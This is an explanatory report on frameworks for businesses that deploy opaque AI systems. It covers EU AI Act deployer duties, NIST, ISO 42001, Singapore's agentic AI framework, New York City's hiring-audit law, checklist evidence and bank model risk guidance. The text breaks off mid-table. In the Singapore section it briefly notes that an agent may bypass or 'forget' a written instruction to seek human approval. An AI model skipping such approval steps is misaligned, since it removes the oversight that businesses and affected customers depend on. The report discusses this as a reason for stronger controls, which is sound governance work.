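# Legal and ethical risk frameworks for businesses that deploy opaque AI systems: testing, supervision and circuit breakers

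## What makes an AI system opaque, and why does that matter to the business using it?

An AI system is opaque when the people who use it cannot follow how it gets from an input to an output. A bank may know that a model scored a loan applicant at 540 out of 1,000 but have no way to retrace how the applicant's income, debts and payment history produced that score. Businesses use such systems to lend money, sort job applications, answer customers and pay invoices, and they remain answerable for much of what the systems do. An applicant wrongly refused a loan will complain to the bank, even if another company wrote the software. Regulators, standards bodies and law firms have published checklists for using opaque systems safely, which largely agree that a business should test the system before relying on it, have people supervise it, and arrange for it to stop when something goes wrong. How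 far a business can follow this advice depends on how much of the system it can see, which varies with the kind of system and the reason it is opaque.

### Complexity and secrecy

Some systems are opaque because they are complicated. A machine-learning model follows a rule that software has fitted to a large set of past cases, not one that a person wrote out. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes the usual result as a complicated and unintuitive mathematical relationship between inputs and outputs. A person can read a model with a dozen adjustable numbers, but the general-purpose models behind chat assistants have billions or trillions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models represent information in such a distributed way that researchers often cannot trace how a particular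 input led to a particular output.

Other systems are opaque because their makers keep them secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical model that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. A trained reviewer could assess the model, but trade secret protection prevents this. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) points out that large models can be opaque even without secrecy, because full access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, may not reveal why it produced a given output.

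A business that buys a system usually faces both. Trade secrecy ordinarily doesn't stop competitors from buying a product, taking it apart and learning how it works. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this does little to expose decision-making systems, because their outputs are separate decisions about many different people, and an outsider can rarely collect enough of them to reconstruct the rule. Some providers also prohibit reverse engineering by contract, as ChatGPT's terms of use do.

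Surveys suggest that many UK financial firms only partly understand the AI they use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used and 34% a complete one. The regulators attributed the shortfall largely to models bought from third parties. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that in the regulators' October 2026 survey, third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material, up from 33% and 35% two years earlier. In the same survey, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied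 mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they were assessing themselves. Since a firm has little reason to understate its understanding to its own regulator, the 24% figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

Scholars disagree about how much of this opacity a buyer has to accept. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats opacity as a lasting property of large neural networks and expresses doubt that explanation methods can reliably identify causes. Cofone and Strandburg think businesses exaggerate it. They argue that whoever chooses the algorithm also chooses how opaque it will be, and that a more explainable model often performs nearly as well. Even when nobody can follow the computation, a provider can disclose what it designed the system to achieve and what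 kind of data it used for training.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. It may be impossible to establish why a large model gave a particular answer, but still possible to establish what its maker built it for and how often it errs. A buyer can negotiate over secrecy, and a provider that wants the sale may agree to disclose its test results or training records. Negotiation can't make a complicated model simple, so a buyer that needs to follow each step from input to answer has to choose a different model.

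### Three kinds of system

A scoring model turns facts about a case into a number, such as the estimated chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Gradient boosting was the most common technique in the 2024 UK survey, at 32% of reported uses. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each a short set of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The score is the sum of all the trees' results. Anyone with the model file can read a single tree, but reading several hundred gives little sense of why one applicant scored 540.

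A business that has bought the model does not usually hold the file. It sees the facts it submits, the score that comes back and, months later, whether the borrower repaid. It can still test the model from outside, because a model of this type returns the same score for the same facts until somebody changes it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes the predictions of modern machine learning as non-reproducible, which is too sweeping for models like these.

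An insurer might use a language model to answer customers who ask, for example, whether their policy covers a burst pipe. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, usually choosing among likely continuations with some randomness, so two customers who type the same question can receive different answers. The insurer can inspect the instructions it wrote for the model, the policy documents it supplied and the transcript of every conversation. It can also check any answer against the wording of the policy, whereas a lender has no comparable way to check a single credit score. But the insurer normally cannot see the training data, and the provider may replace the model without changing the product's name. An insurer that downloads a model's weights and runs it can keep the version fixed, but having the weights brings it little closer to knowing why the model told a customer that the pipe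 was covered.

An agent takes actions, typically through a language model connected to other software. The model reads a task and selects a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which selects the next step. A manufacturer could have an agent pay its suppliers by reading each invoice, matching it to an order and scheduling the transfer. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which an agent can run through in seconds without a visible break. They propose a record that links the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect, with a further entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

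For the manufacturer, such a record would show which invoice the agent opened, which order it matched to the invoice, and whom it paid, how much and when. Agents can therefore leave a fuller record than scoring models do. But the record does not explain why the model matched the invoice to the wrong order, and the money may be gone by the time anyone reads it. UK financial firms have been cautious about letting agents take such actions. DIGIT reports that 80% of those that completed the 2026 survey had deployed some kind of agent, but no more than 9% expected agents to be executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year.

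### Providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of AI systems from deployers. Under *Article 3*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is one "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A business can be both, as when a bank builds a scoring model and runs it on its own customers. By the wording of the definition, a bank also has both roles if it commissions the model from a contractor and puts it into service under the bank's name.

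When the provider and deployer are separate companies, the legal duty often falls on the deployer, while the provider holds the information about the system. The deployer chose the system, deals with the person affected and makes the decision that person may want to challenge. Bengio and colleagues observe that providers of general-purpose models know what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. They add that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, which makes it hard to trace harm to any one design choice. In the insurer's case, one company may have trained the model and a second built the chat product, while the insurer wrote the instructions and the customer phrased the question badly.

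A business may still not know how well an AI system works after using it. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision-making AI to what economists call credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using them. But they also note that the business deploying a system is often the only party that can observe how well it works on real cases. The manufacturer, unlike the company that trained the model, knows which suppliers complained about missing payments. A deployer that never collects such evidence is partly responsible for not knowing how well its system works. Cofone and Strandburg suspect that opacity sometimes suits deployers as well as providers, because it spares both from accounting for their choices.

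Several kinds of law can apply to a business that deploys an AI system. Negligence law makes a business pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that using an unpredictable system may itself be negligent where users can foresee dangerous outcomes. Discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex, and in many countries it also covers neutral-looking rules that unjustifiably disadvantage one group. Consumer protection law forbids a business from misleading customers or treating them unfairly, whether through its staff or a chat assistant. Data protection law governs the use of personal information and, in the EU and the UK, gives people rights over significant decisions that a business makes solely by automated means. Product liability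 law mainly covers manufacturers of defective products, but it can extend to a deployer that substantially modifies a system or resells it under its own name. Some sectors have additional rules, such as the US requirement that lenders give refused applicants specific reasons. How courts apply these rules to a business that could not see inside its own system is less settled.

### People in the loop and on the loop

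Much of the advice to deployers relies on human supervision, which comes in two main forms. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. For example, the manufacturer's agent prepares a payment and a clerk releases it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends payments by itself while someone watches the totals and exceptions and can step in. The first arrangement gives a person the chance to catch every error before it takes effect, but someone must spend time on every case. The second costs far less per case, but some errors will take effect before anyone notices them.

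Real deployments often mix in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision. In the 2026 UK survey reported by DIGIT, 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules. In 22% of firms, agents needed human approval only for certain actions, which puts a person in the loop for those actions and at most on the loop for the rest. Only 2% of firms had agents that initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement in real time. The categories overlap because one firm may run several agents on different terms. They describe how firms have arranged supervision on paper, but don't measure how carefully a person reads a payment before approving it.

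### An example lender

A hypothetical consumer lender buys a scoring model from a specialist provider. It handles 10,000 applications a month, or 500 on each of 20 working days. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1,000, and the lender's software approves those at or above the lender's chosen cut-off and refuses the rest. Two per cent of these decisions are wrong, meaning that a careful loan officer with all the facts would have decided the other way. That makes 10 wrong decisions a day, 200 a month and 2,400 a year. Later repayment is only a rough guide to which decisions were wrong, because borrowers default on some sound loans and repay some reckless ones.

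The lender can see a good deal:

- the facts in each application and the score that comes back;
- the cut-off, and how many applicants fall on either side of it;
- complaints, and the repayment record of everyone it approved.

The lender cannot see the formula that produces the score, or the records of past borrowers that the provider used to train the model. It has a summary of the provider's test results but not the tests themselves. Unless the contract requires notice, it may not learn that the provider has updated the model. It may have no record of its applicants' ethnicity, in which case it cannot tell from its own files whether the model refuses one group more often than another.

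The lender also does not know the 2% error rate, which the example assumes. It would have to estimate the rate from the evidence it has, which reveals bad approvals more reliably than wrongful refusals. A bad approval tends to lead to missed payments within a year or two. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, that person borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the lender's records will not show the mistake unless the person complains.

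## What do the deployment checklists ask for, and are they followed?

Most of the published advice on using opaque systems safely is voluntary for businesses. The main exception is Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which will place legal duties on deployers from December 2027 at the earliest. Evidence about whether businesses follow the advice is limited, and the best of it concerns a New York City law on hiring software.

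### Voluntary frameworks

American businesses often start with *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. It sorts its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. I.S. Partners, a compliance firm, summarises governing as setting up oversight, accountability and policies, and mapping as understanding a system's context, the people with a stake in it and what it depends on. The business then measures performance and risk, and manages the risks by deciding which to reduce first. The lender might map its model by recording that the model refuses applicants with no person involved, measure it by comparing scores with later repayment, and manage it by sending scores near the cut-off to a loan officer.

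NIST describes its framework as voluntary on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, though Texas, for one, gives businesses some legal credit for following it. NIST also publishes "profiles" that apply the framework's general advice to one technology or sector. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, in April 2026. A related profile ties AI to NIST's separate cybersecurity framework. National Law Review dates the preliminary draft to December 2025, and NIST's cybersecurity centre has since renamed the profile the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

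NIST is also revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A lender would still have good reason to check whether its model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another, because discrimination law applies whatever NIST recommends.

Businesses that want a certificate to show customers tend to use ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The standard covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. The business must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct what it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls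 listed in an annex. An outside auditor can certify the management system, but the certificate doesn't cover the performance of any particular model. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certified lender could still make ten wrong decisions a day.

Singapore has written more specific advice for AI agents. Its digital ministry announced the first version in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, issued version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

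IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises businesses to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and train the staff who use it. The limits depend on how much damage an agent could do and how likely it is to go wrong. An agent that can only read a database poses less risk than one that can change it, and a meeting booked by mistake is easier to reverse than a contract signed by mistake. The framework also treats an outside supplier's agent as riskier where the business can see and control less of what it does. A manufacturer following this advice might let its payment agent read order records but not edit them, and require a clerk to approve payments above a set amount.

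IMDA recommends enforcing such approvals through the surrounding software where possible, because the model may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first. The May version adds advice to monitor how often human reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a clerk who approves every payment within two seconds is probably not reading the invoices.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) highlights the case studies in the new version. In one, the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A reviewer examines a sample of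 the automated decisions every two weeks. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it does not give an error rate or the reviews' findings, which would be more useful to a business deciding whether to copy the arrangement.

### The EU's duties for deployers

Article 26 covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems for listed purposes, including recruitment and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or serve as its safety component. The lender's scoring model would therefore be high-risk. An insurer's chat assistant that answers questions about policies ordinarily would not be, and neither would a manufacturer's payment agent, although Singapore's framework treats financial transactions as one of the riskier uses of agents.

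Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text, the lender would have to:

- use the model according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it operates;
- assign human overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data;
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months, if it holds them;
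- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

If the lender has reason to think that using the model as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

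The lender depends on the provider for much of this, because it can only follow the instructions it receives and keep the logs it can reach. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to test a system before using it. The Act gives that task mainly to providers, who must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, so this part of Article 26 may add little to what a bank's supervisors already expect.

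The duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but EU legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), saying that technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were running late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Both dates cover deployers' duties as well as providers', according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, an unofficial guide. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that other parts of the Act are already in force, including transparency rules that have applied since August 2026.

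If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Cooley, a law firm, interprets the exemption as covering every unit of the same type and model. On that reading, the lender could buy a scoring model in November 2027 and stay outside Article 26 for years. To be sure it was still exempt, it would need to know whether the provider's updates amounted to a significant change, and the provider may not tell it enough to judge.

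The same regulation removes one obstacle to testing for discrimination. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, but the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use it when they needed it to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this exception to deployers, where the use is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A lender with no record of its applicants' ethnicity would still have to collect or estimate it.

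### What the lists have in common

Law firms turn these documents, and many local laws, into shorter lists for clients. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes for businesses to prioritise, beginning with the new deadlines. These lists are useful for finding out what has changed, but the details are worth checking against the law. Cooley, for example, describes the duty to promote AI literacy among staff as shifting towards the Commission and member states, but according to the regulation's preamble, providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy.

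DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) offers a more practical list for employers under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain software used to screen candidates. It advises them to inventory their hiring software, including tools they bought, and to record how much weight each tool's output carries. They should also obtain a compliant audit rather than assume the vendor's is enough, check their public notices, and keep records of all this. It also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, a service that law firms sell. Privilege can keep the findings out of an opponent's hands in a lawsuit, which makes this sensible advice for a client but does little for a rejected candidate who wants to know what the review found.

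The table compares what a business that uses AI should do according to each document. A counterfactual test runs the same case twice with one fact changed, such as the applicant's sex, to see whether the output changes. An automatic stop halts or restricts a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

| Document | Risk management | Testing | Counterfactual tests | Understandable decisions | Supervision | Automatic stops |
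|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes, the main purpose | Yes, before and during use | Not named | Explain and document the model | Define and assess oversight | Means to switch off; no set trigger |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, certifiable) | Yes, the main purpose | Yes, mainly for developers | Not named | Information for users and others | In its guidance | Monitoring; no set trigger |
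| Article 26 (binding from 2027 or 2028) | Monitor use and report risks | No test before use | No | Notice of AI use; a right to explanation is in Article 86 | Yes, by competent people with authority | People must suspend a risky system |
| IMDA framework for agents (voluntary) | Yes, before deployment | Accuracy, adherence to policy, use of tools | Not among its headline tests | Traceable actions; users told what the agent can do | Approval at important steps | Guardrails; pauses for approval at set limits |
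| DLA Piper list (advice on a binding law) | Inventory and records | Yearly bias audit | No; the audit compares groups | Notice of the traits assessed | Not on the list | No |

Every document asks for some form of risk management, and all but DLA Piper's narrower list ask for human supervision. Testing is nearly as common, although Article 26 leaves most of it to the provider. Counterfactual tests and automatic stops are much rarer. NIST and the ISO committee probably left them out because their documents set out results and let each business choose the technique. A threshold that suits a lender would also make no sense for a hospital. As a result, a business can satisfy most of these documents without deciding in advance what would make it switch a system off.

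The documents offer little evidence that their recommendations reduce errors. NIST developed its framework through public drafts, comments and workshops, and committees of experts write ISO standards. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and on case studies that companies supplied. Such consultation helps show which practices businesses find workable, but agreement among practitioners doesn't establish that supervision or documentation catches mistakes. Companies are also unlikely to volunteer case studies of their own failures, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier. Four of the five documents recommend human oversight, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they drew on one another, and NIST meant its framework to build on and align with other organisations' work.

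### Surveys of adoption

Companies that sell AI governance products pay for many of the surveys on whether businesses follow such advice. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the governance software company Credo AI, found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, which could mean anything from holding one committee meeting to completing a full inventory of systems. Most respondents had a professional interest in the subject, so the figure is probably higher than it would be among businesses in general.

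IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* is bleaker. The Ponemon Institute carried out the research at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission. These organisations may be worse run than average, and IBM, which paid for the research, benefits from alarming results because it sells security and governance software.

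In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of UK financial firms, which had no vendor involvement, 84% had named someone accountable for their approach to AI. Naming a person is among the easiest items on any checklist. Since most firms still relied mainly on suppliers' assurances in 2026, many accountable people probably have little independent evidence to work with. All these surveys rely on self-reporting, and none establishes whether a policy changed how anyone used a system.

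### New York City's hiring law

Outsiders can check some of what New York City's Local Law 144 requires, because employers have to publish their audit results. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city has needed an independent bias audit no more than a year old. It must post a summary on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, invites the public to report employers that fail to do so. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

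Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and candidate notices from 13 (about 3%).

Those figures do not mean that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the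 term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

They also point out that staying silent may be cheaper. A year of maximum daily fines comes to $547,500, whereas a published audit showing unequal results could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. An employer that considered only its own legal risk might well prefer not to find out whether its results are unequal.

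The published audits also have weaknesses. Their central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet any minimum ratio.

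Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose another 20 women applied in the example above, did not state their sex, and were all rejected. The women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 0.33, and the true impact ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that once they allowed for missing data, many of the tools could have fallen below the threshold.

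The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's account, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same audits. The department had not followed its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits. The potential violations were therefore all among employers that had made a visible effort to comply, and the review did not cover those that published nothing.

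Complaints could not replace inspections, because the city's helpline often failed to pass them on. When the Comptroller's staff called it to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published, but this may not mean that candidates were content.

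Timko and Schmidt's account gives reason to doubt DLA Piper's prediction of stricter enforcement. They work for a consultancy that sells these bias audits, and they tell employers to prepare for tougher oversight. Yet they report that the department fully accepted only ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused to look for potential violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. An employer that has published nothing still seems unlikely to hear from the department unless someone complains.

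### Whether checklists change what people do

Completing every item on a checklist may not improve a business's decisions. Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for AI fairness. The practitioners described fairness work as ad hoc and dependent on a few committed individuals, who often had to push against deadlines. They thought a checklist could give those people a recognised reason to raise concerns and slow a launch, but worried that colleagues would treat it as a set of boxes to tick. The researchers concluded that a checklist had to fit into a team's existing work and have the organisation's support. They did not test whether using one made AI systems fairer.

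Medicine has tested checklists on a larger scale than anyone appears to have attempted for AI. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 operations at eight hospitals around the world before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%.

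Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance, and complications barely changed. Given the margin of error, the true reduction in deaths could have been up to about a fifth, but not close to the halving in the earlier study.

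Differences in patients and hospitals are probably part of the reason the results differ. Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the eight-hospital study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Most of that study's improvement came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Because neither study had a control group, some of the 2009 result may have come from other improvements at the hospitals, or from staff taking more care while researchers were watching.

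The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered as well. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams trained the staff and collected data in the operating room. Even so, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly universal use to the government, which published the figures. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial alongside the Ontario study that the most likely reason for its result was that staff had not really used the checklist. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which Haugen and colleagues published in 2015, offers some support for the idea that careful introduction improves results. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% as departments adopted the checklist in turn, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

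New York's hiring law has more in common with Ontario than with the eight hospitals. The city required employers to produce a document, seldom checked its quality, and gave them little help in using it to improve their hiring. The steps on AI checklists are also less well proven than those on the surgical one. Doctors already had good evidence that giving antibiotics shortly before an incision prevents infections, so the list only had to make sure that somebody gave them. A business that appoints a competent overseer, as Article 26 requires, can't be nearly as confident that the overseer will catch wrong decisions.

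A deployer can reduce the problem by rewriting vague items as tasks that somebody did or didn't do. Instead of "ensure adequate oversight", the lender's list could require a loan officer to re-decide 50 recent applications each week without seeing the score, and record every disagreement. At the assumed error rate of 2%, a careful officer with all the facts would find about one wrong decision a week.

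## How is an AI system brought into a company's risk management?

Banks have long used model risk management for the statistical models they use in lending and trading. They list the models they rely on, check and approve them, and monitor how they perform. US regulators set out the best-known version of this practice in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with looser guidance that leaves out the newest kinds of AI. Businesses outside banking don't have to follow either version, but they can use the same steps.

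### From inventory to retirement

A business starts with an inventory of every AI system it uses, recording each one's supplier, version and job. Without an inventory, it tends to overlook systems that came inside other software, such as a ranking feature in a recruitment package, and tools that employees signed up for on their own. The business then names an owner for each system, who answers for its results. If nobody owns the lender's scoring model, the credit department can treat a run of odd refusals as a software fault while the IT department treats it as a lending problem. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, insists that the owner be a person, not a committee.

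The owner records what the system is for, which data it may use, which actions it may take, and what is off limits. This record matters most once the system seems to be working well, because the business may then extend it to new uses. A lender that bought a model for small personal loans, for example, might start using it for car loans without testing it on car buyers. The business then assigns the system a risk tier, often high, medium or low, which determines how much checking it gets. Without tiers, every system has to get the same review. If that review is thorough, staff will be tempted to hide small tools from it, and if it is quick, it will be too light for a model that refuses loans.

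In validation, people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval write a report on its performance and limits. Without this report, the only evidence comes from the supplier and the manager who chose the supplier. Someone with the authority to reject the system then reads the report and approves the system, rejects it, or approves it on conditions with deadlines. Without a formal approval step, a lender's trial on 50 applications can expand to all applications without anyone having decided that it should.

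After launch, the business checks the system's results against limits it set at approval, partly to catch drift, a change in the incoming cases or the system that makes earlier test results unreliable. If the lender starts advertising to students, for example, its model will score many people unlike those in the supplier's tests. Deliberate changes go through change control, in which someone records each new version, instruction or cut-off and decides whether it needs new tests before it goes live. Without that record, a lender whose refusals suddenly rise may be unable to tell whether the applicants or the model changed.

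Incident reports collect errors and near misses in one place. Without them, ten loan officers might each correct one strange refusal without noticing that the ten cases together point to a fault. When a system is retired, its owner switches it off, withdraws its access to other systems and keeps any records the business might need in a dispute. An agent that isn't retired properly may still have working credentials for the company's bank account.

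### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. American Banker traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that badly underestimated how many investments could fail together.

The regulators defined model risk as the harm that can follow from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. An accurate model can therefore still be risky, for example if a lender applies it to the wrong kind of loan. The regulators asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's weaknesses, have no stake in its approval, and have enough influence to get it changed. They expected validators to check whether the model's design made sense, whether it still worked as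 intended, and whether its predictions matched what happened. Suppose the lender's model gives each of 1,000 approved borrowers a 4% chance of default. About 40 should default, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 55. Seventy defaults would suggest a fault in the model or a change in the economy, and the lender would need to find out which.

The 2011 guidance also asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. It applied the same principles to models that banks bought. A bank was to ask the seller for test results and evidence of how the model was developed, then compare the model's predictions with the bank's own outcomes.

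On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026, Bulletin 2026-13). It keeps the main parts of the old approach, including validation, monitoring, clear responsibilities and checks on suppliers' models. But the agencies now want each bank to adapt these to its own size and risks, and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

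The definition of a model is now narrower and covers only complex quantitative methods that draw on statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A credit-scoring model still falls within the definition. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they would ask banks about their use of such systems before deciding what to do.

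The agencies also state that failing to comply with the guidance will not bring supervisory criticism. This changes less than it appears to, because the OCC's existing rules already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners can still criticise a practice that threatens the bank's soundness or harms consumers, and they may cite guidance as an example of good practice. An examiner could therefore still fault a bank that ignored Bulletin 2026-13 if it was lending through a model that nobody had checked in three years.

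The exclusion of newer AI has divided opinion. The American Bankers Association welcomed the room for innovation, according to a commentary in American Banker. The commentary agrees that rules designed for predictable statistical models fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another, just as banks were starting to connect several AI agents so that one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have similar worries and want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

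### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The attached framework helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service. Following a September 2026 executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, not a more advanced technology. The OCC notes that the framework mainly suits generative and agentic systems, while Bulletin 2026-13 continues to cover other models.

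The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". Human supervision and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human supervision, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
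| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance, human supervision, performance monitoring, reporting |
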